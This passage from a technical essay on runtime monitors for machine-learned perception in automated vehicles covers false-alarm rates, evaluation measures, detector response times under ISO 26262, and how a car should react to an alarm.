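Successive frames look alike, however, so they are not independent. A man in a carnival costume stays in view for several seconds. Some of the causes Hodge and colleagues list for unusual images, such as a blurred camera or heavier fog than the designers expected, can last for hours.

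A simple model shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of frames per hour, p the share that cause a false alarm, and a the probability that the frame after a false alarm causes another one. The number of runs of at least k false alarms per hour is then

N × p × (1 − a) × a^(k−1)

With false alarms on 1 per cent of frames and a rule of five in a row, the results are:

| Chance that the next frame also causes a false alarm | False stops |
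|---|---|
| 1% (independent frames) | one in 280,000 hours |
| 50% | 11 an hour |
| 90% | 24 an hour |

At 90 per cent, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 4 frames in 10 million, instead of 3 in 100. The developer therefore has to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur. Measuring false alarms is much easier than measuring coverage, because it needs only ordinary driving, not a collection of model errors. If the stops occur independently and the driving is typical, about 3,000 hours without a false stop would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

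### Most alarms are false when errors are rare

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. Let e be the share of frames on which the model makes a dangerous error, c the share of those errors that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate on all other frames. Then

P(error | alarm) = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

For a detector that catches 90 per cent of errors and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of other frames, the result depends almost entirely on e:

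| Model makes a dangerous error on | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 frame in 10 | 91% |
| 1 frame in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 frame in 100,000 | 0.09% |

In the last row, the model makes 360 errors in 1,000 hours. The detector flags 324 of them, along with about 360,000 frames that the model handled correctly. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 9 in a million. A better perception model lowers the share of alarms that are real. If retraining halves the model's errors, that share also falls by about half, although the detector is the same.

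A test set with many errors hides this effect. A developer who tests on 100 misses and 900 correct frames would find that nine alarms in ten are real, but that share would be much lower on the road, where misses are rarer.

### Three measures for a monitor

Developers need to weigh what a detector prevents against what it interrupts. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures for this. It first defines two scores for what happens after each input: a safety score S, which is low if an accident follows, and a mission score M, which is high if the machine gets on with its task. The measures are averages over all inputs:

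- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest version, the model's output for each image counts as either right or wrong. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the model errs and the monitor raises an alarm, and residual hazard is the share on which the model errs without an alarm. Availability cost is the share of all images on which the monitor raises a false alarm.

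In the ten-frame example used earlier to explain thresholds, the detector caught three of the four misses and raised one false alarm at a threshold of 0.55. Its safety gain is therefore 0.3, its residual hazard 0.1 and its availability cost 0.1. Its coverage is the safety gain divided by the total hazard, 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is one in six, or 17 per cent, which is higher than the availability cost because it counts only the six frames that the model handled correctly.

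This version treats all errors as equally dangerous, but misreading a 30 speed limit sign as a 20 does less harm than misreading a stop sign as a 30. A developer can account for this by giving the two errors different safety scores. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* has since applied the same measures to a monitor for automated driving.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues used the simple version to test the three runway monitors described earlier: the rules on the aircraft's position and attitude (ODD), the four image statistics (OOD), and box abstraction on the model's outputs (out-of-model-scope). The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the model had seen in training. The model made an error on 20.2 per cent of the images. The table gives all results as shares of the whole test set:

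| Monitors | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct images rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
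| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about 215 of the model's 447 errors (48 per cent). They also rejected about 690 images that the model had handled correctly, which is 39 per cent of the correctly handled images and 31 per cent of all images. Only about a quarter of the alarms flagged actual errors, even though the model erred on one image in five. In normal service, where errors should be much rarer, that share would be lower still.

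The three monitors together did only slightly better than random rejection, although, as Dario and colleagues stress, each catches some errors that the others miss. The monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. Among the images that the monitors accepted, the model was still wrong on 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without any monitor. The out-of-model-scope monitor did best relative to chance, catching 20 per cent of the errors by rejecting 11 per cent of the images, while the other two were hardly better than chance.

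The test somewhat overstates the ODD monitor's false alarms, because the test set includes images from outside the permitted landing approach, which the monitor is supposed to reject even if the model gets them right. An aircraft on a normal approach would trigger it less often. But even without the ODD monitor, the other two wrongly rejected 20 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for use in safety-critical systems, and leave a detailed analysis of the consequences to later work.

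### Catching every error by rejecting everything

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor, again as shares of all images:

| Corruption | Model errors | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, lightest | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% |
| Noise, heaviest | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
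| Fog, heaviest | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% |

The monitor caught every error in the noisy images, which would count as 100 per cent coverage, but it did so by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the lightly noisy images and all of the heavily noisy ones. Turning the model off for every noisy image would have worked as well.

The availability cost is lower for heavy noise than for light noise because the model was wrong on so many of the heavily noisy images that few correct predictions remained for the monitor to reject. A developer who compared only the availability costs would wrongly conclude that the monitor had become more selective.

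Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because these corruptions are relatively rare. This is reasonable for a camera fault, but less so for fog at an airport where fog is common. Even in the heaviest fog, the model located the runway correctly in 71 per cent of the images, and the monitor would have withheld nearly all of those correct results.

### One alarm can end the trip

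Counting images can also understate the cost of false alarms, because one alarm may affect everything that follows. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* demonstrates this in a driving simulator, with a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The monitor raises an alarm if the image has too little contrast or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm stops the car at once, and the car does not start again. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, rain and glare, and evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

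| What the evaluation counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76 per cent of the model's errors on individual frames and wrongly rejected only 6.5 per cent of frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80 per cent. A single false alarm was enough to end a drive, and a 6.5 per cent rate means about 14 false alarms in each 220-frame run.

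The set-up is harsher than real traffic, since a real car could drive on once the alarm had cleared. The simulated car also braked unrealistically fast, stopping from one frame to the next. The result still shows that developers cannot judge availability from a frame-level false-alarm rate unless they also specify what the car does after an alarm.

### False alarms can cause accidents

A false alarm can itself be dangerous. In SMIRK, the simulated braking system discussed earlier, a false alarm cancels braking for a real pedestrian. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* gives another example, a drone that has lost its position and must choose a landing site from a camera image. A monitor checks each candidate site, and if it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good site can therefore send the drone onto a road.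 The monitor removed 80 per cent of the hazard when the researchers counted candidate sites separately, but only about a third when they compared the places where the drone would finally have landed.

For the emergency brake, the main danger is a rear-end collision, which adds a second term to the earlier formula for the remaining risk:

R = R₀ × (1 − d) + F × q

The first term is still the rate of hazardous misses that remain despite the detector. In the second, F is the rate of false stops and q is the probability that a false stop causes a collision. In the earlier example, the detector prevented nine hazardous misses per million kilometres. If one false stop in 1,000 causes a collision, the detector does more harm than good once it makes more than one false stop every 110 kilometres. If one false stop in 20 causes a collision, the limit is one every 5,600 kilometres. This treats all collisions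 as equally severe, although hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than a rear-end collision between two cars.

Investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, give some idea of the effects of unexpected braking on real roads. In these cases the system braked because it wrongly perceived an obstacle, not because an input detector raised an alarm, but the danger to a following driver is the same.

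| Vehicles | Reports | Reports alleging a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | about 25,900 | 0 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 31 |
| Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks | 347 | 24 |

The Tesla investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the reports concerned about 25,900 of them. Drivers complained that their cars slowed unexpectedly under cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems. According to NHTSA (2026), a car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Tesla changed the software in 2022, and complaints to the regulator fell to 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure was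 not a finding that no defect exists.

The other cases concern automatic emergency braking. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA (2025) reports that Honda attributed some complaints to customers who did not understand the system's limits, while many owners said dealers had called the braking normal. The figures for the CR-V and Accord count only complaints made directly to NHTSA. Including reports from other sources, NHTSA lists 47 crashes that may be related. The truck case is the most serious, with 13 injury incidents and one fatal incident among the reports NHTSA reviewed. *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line, adds that false braking brought some trucks to a complete stop in a travel lane.

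These ratios can't be used as q, because people are more likely to report a crash than a scare. But the difference between the cars and the trucks suggests that q depends heavily on how hard the vehicle brakes and whether a driver can override the braking. A driverless car that stops in its lane after a false alarm would be closer to the trucks.

Some false braking comes from faults outside a learned model. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes radar software that failed to save its settings and used a sensor position too far to the left. Trucks could then brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane. A detector that compared the radar with a camera might have caught the error, but it could also raise false alarms whenever their readings differed for harmless reasons.

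Drivers may also respond to false alarms by switching the system off. Suppose an emergency braking system prevents 90 of 100 collisions without a detector and 99 with one. If the detector's false alarms lead more than 9 per cent of drivers to switch the whole system off, the fleet will have more collisions than it had without the detector.

### Reducing false alarms

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but it lets more errors through. A detector with a lower availability cost is not necessarily better. In another experiment from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, two monitors checked a classifier of small photographs, some with altered brightness. The monitor with half the availability cost rejected 23 per cent of the images and caught 23 per cent of the errors, no better than rejecting images at random. The other rejected 49 per cent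 of the images and caught 57 per cent of the errors.

Waiting for repeated alarms removes isolated false alarms but delays the reaction, and it does little against false alarms that persist. In the model above, where a false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, the developer would have to require about 100 alarms in a row before stopping the car to bring a 1 per cent false-alarm rate within the limit of one stop per 1,000 hours. That would take ten seconds, and the car would have passed the woman with the umbrella long before then.

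A developer can also run the detector only when an alarm could matter. SMIRK, for example, checks the camera image only after the radar has reported an object less than four seconds away. If the radar reported such an object in 2 per cent of frames, the emergency brake's 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about seven. But the detector would miss any error involving a person the radar had not reported.

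The runway results suggest that monitoring the model's outputs instead of the image can also help. On ordinary images, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor, with less than half the loss of availability. But it caught only 12 per cent of the errors on lightly noisy images and 6 per cent on heavily noisy ones, while the OOD monitor caught them all.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each catches 90 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of other frames, and their results are independent, the pair catches 81 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 0.01 per cent of other frames. Two detectors that both react to fog or to costumes will agree on many of their false alarms, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

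Developers can also collect the frames that caused false alarms and add them to the detector's examples of normal input. This works well for something harmless and common, such as the shadow of a bridge. But the detector may then also accept similar frames on which the model fails, such as one with a person standing in that shadow.

Finally, the developer can make each false alarm less harmful by having the car slow down instead of stopping. Judging by the Tesla reports, brief slowing rarely leads to a collision when a driver can override it. But if the alarm is real, a car that only slows down may still hit the pedestrian.

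## How quickly must a detector respond?

The car keeps moving while the detector waits for repeated alarms, so the time a detector takes determines which collisions it can still prevent.

### The timing chain in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sets the time limit through the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI), which runs from a fault to the earliest possible hazardous event. The engineering blogger nvdungx, in *ISO26262*, explains what has to fit inside it. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault to its detection, and the fault reaction time interval runs from detection to the safe state. The requirement is

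detection time + reaction time < FTTI

Suppose one of two accelerator pedal sensors fails, and the car could surge forward 200 milliseconds later. The timeline might be:

- 0 ms: the sensor starts to give a wrong reading.
- 40 ms: a comparator reports that the two sensors disagree.
- 100 ms: the controller has cut the engine's power, which is the safe state.
- 200 ms: without the comparator, the car could have surged forward.

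Detection takes 40 milliseconds and the reaction 60, which leaves a margin of 100.

The end of the interval is often harder to determine than the start. In nvdungx's example, the wrong speed takes 20 milliseconds to reach a car's dashboard, and the driver needs another half second to glance at it and brake suddenly, so the FTTI is 520 milliseconds. Engineers can measure the 20 milliseconds, but the half second is an assumption about drivers. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) confirms that engineers commonly rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins. ISO 26262 calls for developers to divide up the interval but offers very little guidance on how to do it, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019).

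### How far away must the pedestrian be?

The car with the emergency brake travels at 50 km/h, so it covers 1.39 metres every 100 milliseconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop. (The 14 metres in earlier examples assumed gentler braking.) The total distance it needs is

D = v × T + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, and T the time from the woman's appearance until the brakes take hold.

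She may appear just after the camera has recorded a frame, so the detector can wait up to 0.1 seconds for its first picture of her. If the car brakes only after five alarms in a row, the wait is up to half a second, in which the car covers nearly 7 metres. Suppose that computing and building up brake pressure take another 0.2 seconds, and that every alarm leads to full braking:

| | One alarm | Five alarms in a row |
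|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for frames | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance covered before the brakes take hold | 4.2 m | 9.7 m |
| Distance at which the car can still stop | 16.2 m | 21.8 m |
| Impact speed if she is 15 m away | 16 km/h | 37 km/h |

With the five-alarm rule, the detector can prevent a collision only if the pedestrian steps out at least 22 metres ahead of the car. Between 10 and 22 metres, it can make the impact less severe. Below 10 metres, the car reaches her before it starts braking.

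Waiting increases stopping distance by a larger proportion at low speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during the wait grows linearly. At 30 km/h the car covers 4.2 metres in half a second and needs 4.3 metres to brake. At 100 km/h it covers 14 metres and needs 48.

For an emergency brake, adding up times instead of distances can give the wrong answer. If the woman is 16.2 metres away, the car would reach her in 1.2 seconds at constant speed. With a single alarm, the car takes about 2 seconds to stop, but it still stops just in front of her because it slows down as it approaches. One solution is to count the reaction as complete when the brakes take hold, and to end the interval when the car is 12 metres from her, the last point at which full braking can prevent the collision.

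### When does the clock start?

The fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) starts when a fault occurs, but no component breaks when a car's model fails to detect a person. The gap in the model's training was already there when the car left the factory. ISO 26262 doesn't specify when the interval should start in such a case, because the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explicitly exclude nominal performance.

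A detector's response time can be measured from the moment the abnormal input appears. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) start counting when simulated rain becomes heavier than any in the training data. This measures how quickly a detector notices the rain, but not whether it does so in time. A detector that takes a minute to recognise an abnormal input is fast enough if the input is fog that comes down 20 minutes before a woman steps in front of a car, but far too slow if it is the umbrella she is carrying.

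Cheng and colleagues measure the time from the first wrong output instead. In their example, a perception model working at 10 frames a second continuously fails to detect an object, and the car brakes fully only when the monitor detects the failure. If the woman steps out 22 metres ahead and the model misses her at once, the car reaches the 12-metre point about 0.7 seconds later. If she was already standing in the road 60 metres ahead when the model first missed her, the car takes 3.5 seconds to reach that point. The FTTI is a minimum, so the developer has to use the shortest time that can plausibly occur within the ODD.

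The moment when a collision becomes unavoidable is more useful as the deadline for a detector's response than as the starting point, because starting there would leave no time to respond. For sudden hazards, the first wrong output is the better starting point because it comes closest to the occurrence of a fault. When conditions worsen gradually, developers can measure from the abnormal input instead, provided that they check the alarm against the same deadline.

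The deadline also affects coverage. Suppose a detector flags 90 of the model's 100 missed pedestrians, but in 20 of those 90 cases the first alarm comes too late for the car to stop. Its coverage is 90 per cent if the developer counts late alarms and 70 per cent otherwise.

A more objective deadline would make such figures easier to compare. Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, acceleration and conditions such as visibility. They inject a fault, measure the time until the score passes a threshold, and take the shortest time for each hazard as its FTTI. A developer could adapt this to perception errors by deleting a pedestrian from the model's output instead of injecting a fault, but would still have to choose the threshold.

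### A detector and a model on one processor

Adding a detector can also slow down the model it monitors, if both run on the same processor. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, looked for the best way to share the available time. They define risk as

R = P(E₀) × S(E₀) + P(E₁) × S(E₁)

E₀ means that the car fails to brake for a hazard, and E₁ means that it brakes when there is no hazard. P is the probability of each event and S is its severity, set at 3 for E₀ and 1 for E₁.

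The car brakes if the model finds an obstacle or the detector raises an alarm. The system discards any result that misses its deadline. Without a detector, the car fails to brake whenever the model overlooks a hazard or finishes late. With a detector, it fails to brake only if the detector also raises no alarm or finishes late. But each alarm on a frame without a hazard adds to E₁.

One test used 50,000 simulated street images with ten levels of artificial rain. The model and the detector were trained on images with at most 10 per cent rain, and anything heavier counted as out-of-distribution. Both ran on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer that had to run them one after the other. The detector ran first because the model would otherwise have occupied the processor for almost the whole period.

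Larger images make hazards easier to find but take longer to process. Yuhas and Easwaran searched for the image sizes, detector type and alarm thresholds with the lowest risk, on the condition that the two networks together used no more processor time than the best model alone:

| | Model alone | With detector | With detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 250 ms | 250 ms | 333 ms | 200 ms |
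| Lowest risk found | 0.634 | 0.210 | 0.274 | No feasible design |
| Model's image size, in pixels | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 | – |
| Detector's image size, in pixels | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 | – |
| Processor time used | 93% | 92% | 66% | – |

Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3 per cent, the absolute difference between 0.634 and 0.210. Relative to the model alone, the risk fell by 67 per cent. To make room for the detector, the model had to use smaller images, so a developer who had optimised the model on its own would have chosen a different size. The longer deadline did not reduce the risk further. They attribute this to the limited accuracy of the networks, though their search method is not guaranteed to find the best design.

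The risk figure calls for caution because any vehicle or pedestrian in the picture counts as a reason to brake, even one in the next lane. A car that braked on every frame would never miss a hazard, so its risk would equal the share of frames without a vehicle or pedestrian. If 80 per cent of frames contained one, constant braking would score 0.20, slightly better than the best design. The study is good evidence that developers should choose the two networks together, but its risk figure is weak evidence of how much safer a real car would be.

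A deadline of 250 milliseconds is also long for a car. If a person appears just after one frame, the camera may not capture them until the next, 250 milliseconds later, and the detector may take another 250 milliseconds to give a result. At 50 km/h the car travels nearly 7 metres in that time, the same distance it would travel if the system waited for five alarms at 10 frames a second.

### Faster computing

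Developers can often speed up a detector without losing much accuracy. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, changed how detectors prepare images and how precisely they store numbers. These changes cut one detector's response time by 37.5 per cent while keeping 96.5 per cent of its AUROC, and another's by 51.2 per cent while keeping 99.3 per cent.

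In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) achieved a much larger speedup for a detector that marks unfamiliar pixels, using a more powerful embedded computer, the Jetson AGX Orin. The detector's final scoring step ran on the general-purpose processor, one class at a time, so every frame's data had to be copied there and back. They moved this step to the graphics processor, replaced the calculation with a precomputed table, and compiled the whole detector for the hardware. The time per frame fell from 240 to 13 milliseconds, which reduces the distance a car travels in that time at 50 km/h from 3.3 metres to 19 centimetres.

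These times are for pictures reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side, and they exclude loading and preparing the image. With 896 pixels, the detector took 28 milliseconds, and its average precision on railway scenes rose from 40 to 47 per cent. A larger problem is that the detector flagged so much of the area around the road that its average precision on LostAndFound, the set of road photographs with small obstacles, was only 0.2 per cent when de Martino and colleagues scored the whole picture. It was 87 per cent when they scored only the road area. A car that used the detector would need some other way to tell which pixels belong to the road, which would take more time.

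Laboratory timings may not hold in a vehicle. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured five driving models on a parked vehicle's computer while its localisation, logging and control software was running. Two of the five missed a 1.2-second deadline on computing time alone, and four missed it on end-to-end delay. A detector would have to share the computer with the same kind of software. Running it on a separate computer can be much slower. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a walking robot sent its data to an external computer, and one check took about three minutes, mainly because of the network.

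### Gathering evidence over several frames

A single-frame detector can respond as soon as it has processed one frame. Other detectors combine several frames, which makes them less sensitive to a single unusual one. The five-alarm rule is a crude way of combining frames because it ignores how unusual each frame is.

A martingale test keeps a running score. For each frame, it calculates p, the share of stored ordinary images that look at least as strange as the frame. It multiplies the score by a factor that is large when p is small, such as 0.5/√p. Suppose the score starts at 1 and the alarm threshold is 100. A frame with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so three such frames in a row bring it to 125 and trigger the alarm. If ordinary frames with p = 0.5 follow the first strange one, each multiplies the score by 0.71, and it drops below 1 after five of them.

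If ordinary frames are independent, the score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) checked this in 300 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft and recorded false alarms in 2 of them. In a separate experiment with a changed camera angle, the test raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after 21.8 time steps on average. At 10 frames a second, that would take 2.2 seconds, and the car with the emergency brake would travel 30 metres in that time.

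Cai and Koutsoukos tested two detectors of this type on a simulated emergency brake. The car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while the rain grew heavier, and the camera recorded 20 frames a second. Both detectors caught all 92 cases of excessive rain, with at most two false alarms in 108 ordinary runs. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.05 seconds), depending on the settings. At 95 km/h the car covers 16 to 28 metres in that time. A sudden change would probably trigger the alarm sooner, because in these tests the first frames beyond the rain limit were barely abnormal.

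One of the detectors examined the most recent 5, 10 or 20 frames and reacted sooner with the longest window, after 12 to 13 frames, than with the shortest, after 15 to 21. Unlike the five-alarm rule, it did not have to wait for the window to fill with abnormal frames. It took about 2 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. The other detector reconstructed each frame several times, which took 19 milliseconds with 5 reconstructions and at least 75 with 20. Frames arrived every 50 milliseconds, so with 20 reconstructions the detector would fall further and further behind.

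Some window-based detectors are even slower. The detector in *Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (2021) requires the score to stay above the threshold for at least ten frames, and it takes 126 milliseconds per decision on a conventional processor. At 10 frames a second, the ten-frame requirement alone would add about a second, and each decision would take longer than the 100 milliseconds between frames.

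A martingale test can also react more slowly after a long uneventful drive. With the factor 0.5/√p, ordinary frames reduce the score by about 18 per cent each on average. After 4,000 of them, less than seven minutes of driving, reaching the threshold would take about 480 frames with p = 0.01 instead of three. Practical tests use better factors, but *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the median delay of one recent test still grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary samples. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this problem by discarding old frames or by not letting the accumulated score fall below zero, but the limit of 1 false alarm in 100 runs then no longer applies, because the test effectively keeps starting again.

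*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats the trade-off between delay and false alarms as a problem of finding a change as quickly as possible within a fixed false-alarm limit. In the classical theory, which goes back to Lorden, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of frames between false alarms and I is the average evidence that each abnormal frame provides. If I is 1, a limit of one false alarm an hour at 10 frames a second costs about 10 frames of delay. One false alarm in 1,000 hours costs about 17. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore adds only seven frames, but the car covers almost 10 metres in that time. The formula also assumes independent frames, which a video does not provide.

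Using more frames may not improve the detector much either. *TRIM* (2026) monitors the internal values of a model that locates objects in three dimensions. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the model's errors, the detector's false-alarm rate was 83 per cent with one frame and 77 per cent with eight, which would still be too high for practical use.

Slow tests are better suited to conditions that develop before anyone is in danger. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a model that examines five frames spread over five seconds and gives a result once or twice a second. The car covers 69 metres in five seconds, so the model cannot help the woman who steps out 22 metres ahead. Other machines may have more time. The simulated taxiing aircraft in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) stays on the runway if an intervention comes within 45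 iterations.

A developer can combine a slow test for fog or heavy rain with a fast detector for sudden hazards. If the slow test has made the car reduce its speed to 30 km/h, the five-alarm rule can prevent a collision with someone who steps out as little as 10 metres ahead. Without that reduction, the minimum distance is 22 metres.

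## What should an automated vehicle do when its detector fires?

An alarm indicates only that the perception model may be wrong about the current frame. The model may have missed a person, detected one who isn't there, or handled the frame correctly. The car has to react even though the alarm doesn't distinguish between these cases. Slowing down in fog is often a good reaction, but every available reaction is dangerous in some situations.

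### Six reactions

| Reaction | When it is safe | When it adds risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the camera frame and rely on other sensors | Radar and lidar cover the same area and work well in the current weather | Heavy rain affects all the sensors, or the task needs a camera, as reading traffic lights does |
| Slow down | Traffic behind has time to adjust | A lorry is close behind, or the car is joining a motorway |
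| Restrict the function, for example by ruling out overtaking | The rest of the driving does not depend on the doubtful input | The alarm comes halfway through the manoeuvre |
| Hand over to a driver | The driver is alert and has several seconds | A person is already in the road, or the driver is asleep |
| Stop in the lane | Traffic is slow, or somebody may be under or beside the car | The car is on a motorway, a level crossing or an ambulance's route |
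| Pull over | The car can still sense the space it has to cross | The doubtful sensor covers that space |

How much the car should slow down depends on how far ahead it can still perceive reliably. Suppose fog reduces that range to 20 metres, the brakes take hold after 0.3 seconds, and the car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The stopping-distance formula then gives a top speed of about 41 km/h.

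The choice between reactions also depends on the probability p that the alarm is real. Suppose that after a real alarm, carrying on always ends in a collision, slowing down does so in 30 per cent of cases and stopping in 5 per cent. Suppose also that slowing causes a collision of its own once in 1,000 times, and stopping once in 50. With these invented figures, the approximate collision risks are:

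| Share of alarms that are real | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.13% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

Slowing down becomes the best choice once p exceeds about 0.14 per cent, and stopping once it exceeds 7.6 per cent. If one stop in ten caused a collision, as might happen on a fast road, the threshold for stopping would rise to about 40 per cent. Most alarms are false when model errors are rare, so a single alarm seldom justifies a stop. The car can slow down at the first alarm and stop only if further evidence, such as a lidar measurement of an object in the road, indicates that a model error is more likely.

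### When doing nothing is an option

An automatic emergency braking system can often simply not brake when its detector fires, because a driver is already steering and watching the road. SMIRK, for example, leaves the driver in control when its detector rejects an object.

The safety argument for an emergency brake depends on "off" being a safe state, so a developer cannot reuse it for a driverless car. If the car's software stopped issuing commands at 50 km/h, the car would travel 14 metres in the next second with nobody steering. Carrying on, slowing down and stopping are all driving decisions, and the car has to make them with the same perception system that the detector has just flagged.

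### Ten seconds for the driver

Cars that drive themselves but can call on a person in the driver's seat fall between these two cases. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for one such system, automated lane keeping. The system drives on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, and the January 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

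When the system can't continue, it must issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The sequence is as follows:

1. The system warns the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It keeps driving and may slow down, but may not normally stop the car.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it must escalate the warning, with vibration if the car is still moving.
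3. If the driver has not taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the first warning.

The system may start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. An input detector's alarm would rarely count as one. It fits better under "unplanned events"; the regulation's examples include bad weather and missing lane markings. The system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects such an event, so the driver would normally still get the full ten seconds.

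While the driver prepares to take over, the car still depends on the perception system that is in doubt. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 163 metres. Unless it slows earlier, it travels more than half a kilometre after the alarm. Handing over is therefore a reasonable response to thickening fog if the car can still drive safely in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, the system must instead perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

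The minimum risk manoeuvre must stop the car where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. This can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. The system turns on the hazard lights and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, although it may brake harder after a severe failure. It may change lanes only if that reduces the risk, and usually not within the first three seconds. To be approved for speeds above 60 km/h, a system must be capable of such lane changes.

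At the end of the manoeuvre, the system switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. This prevents an unreliable system from driving away, but it would be a problem for a driverless car, which has nobody inside to provide the input.

### New rules for cars without a driver

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, for countries with different approval systems. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the automotive security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a person as a fallback from those that don't. If the person is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition"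 by itself.

That term replaces "minimal risk", which could suggest that no safer outcome exists. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in May, set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in table entries on this fallback, the same value as in Regulation 157. Otherwise, the new rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A developer will therefore have to argue that the vehicle's reaction to an alarm is safe, and keep checking that claim on the road.

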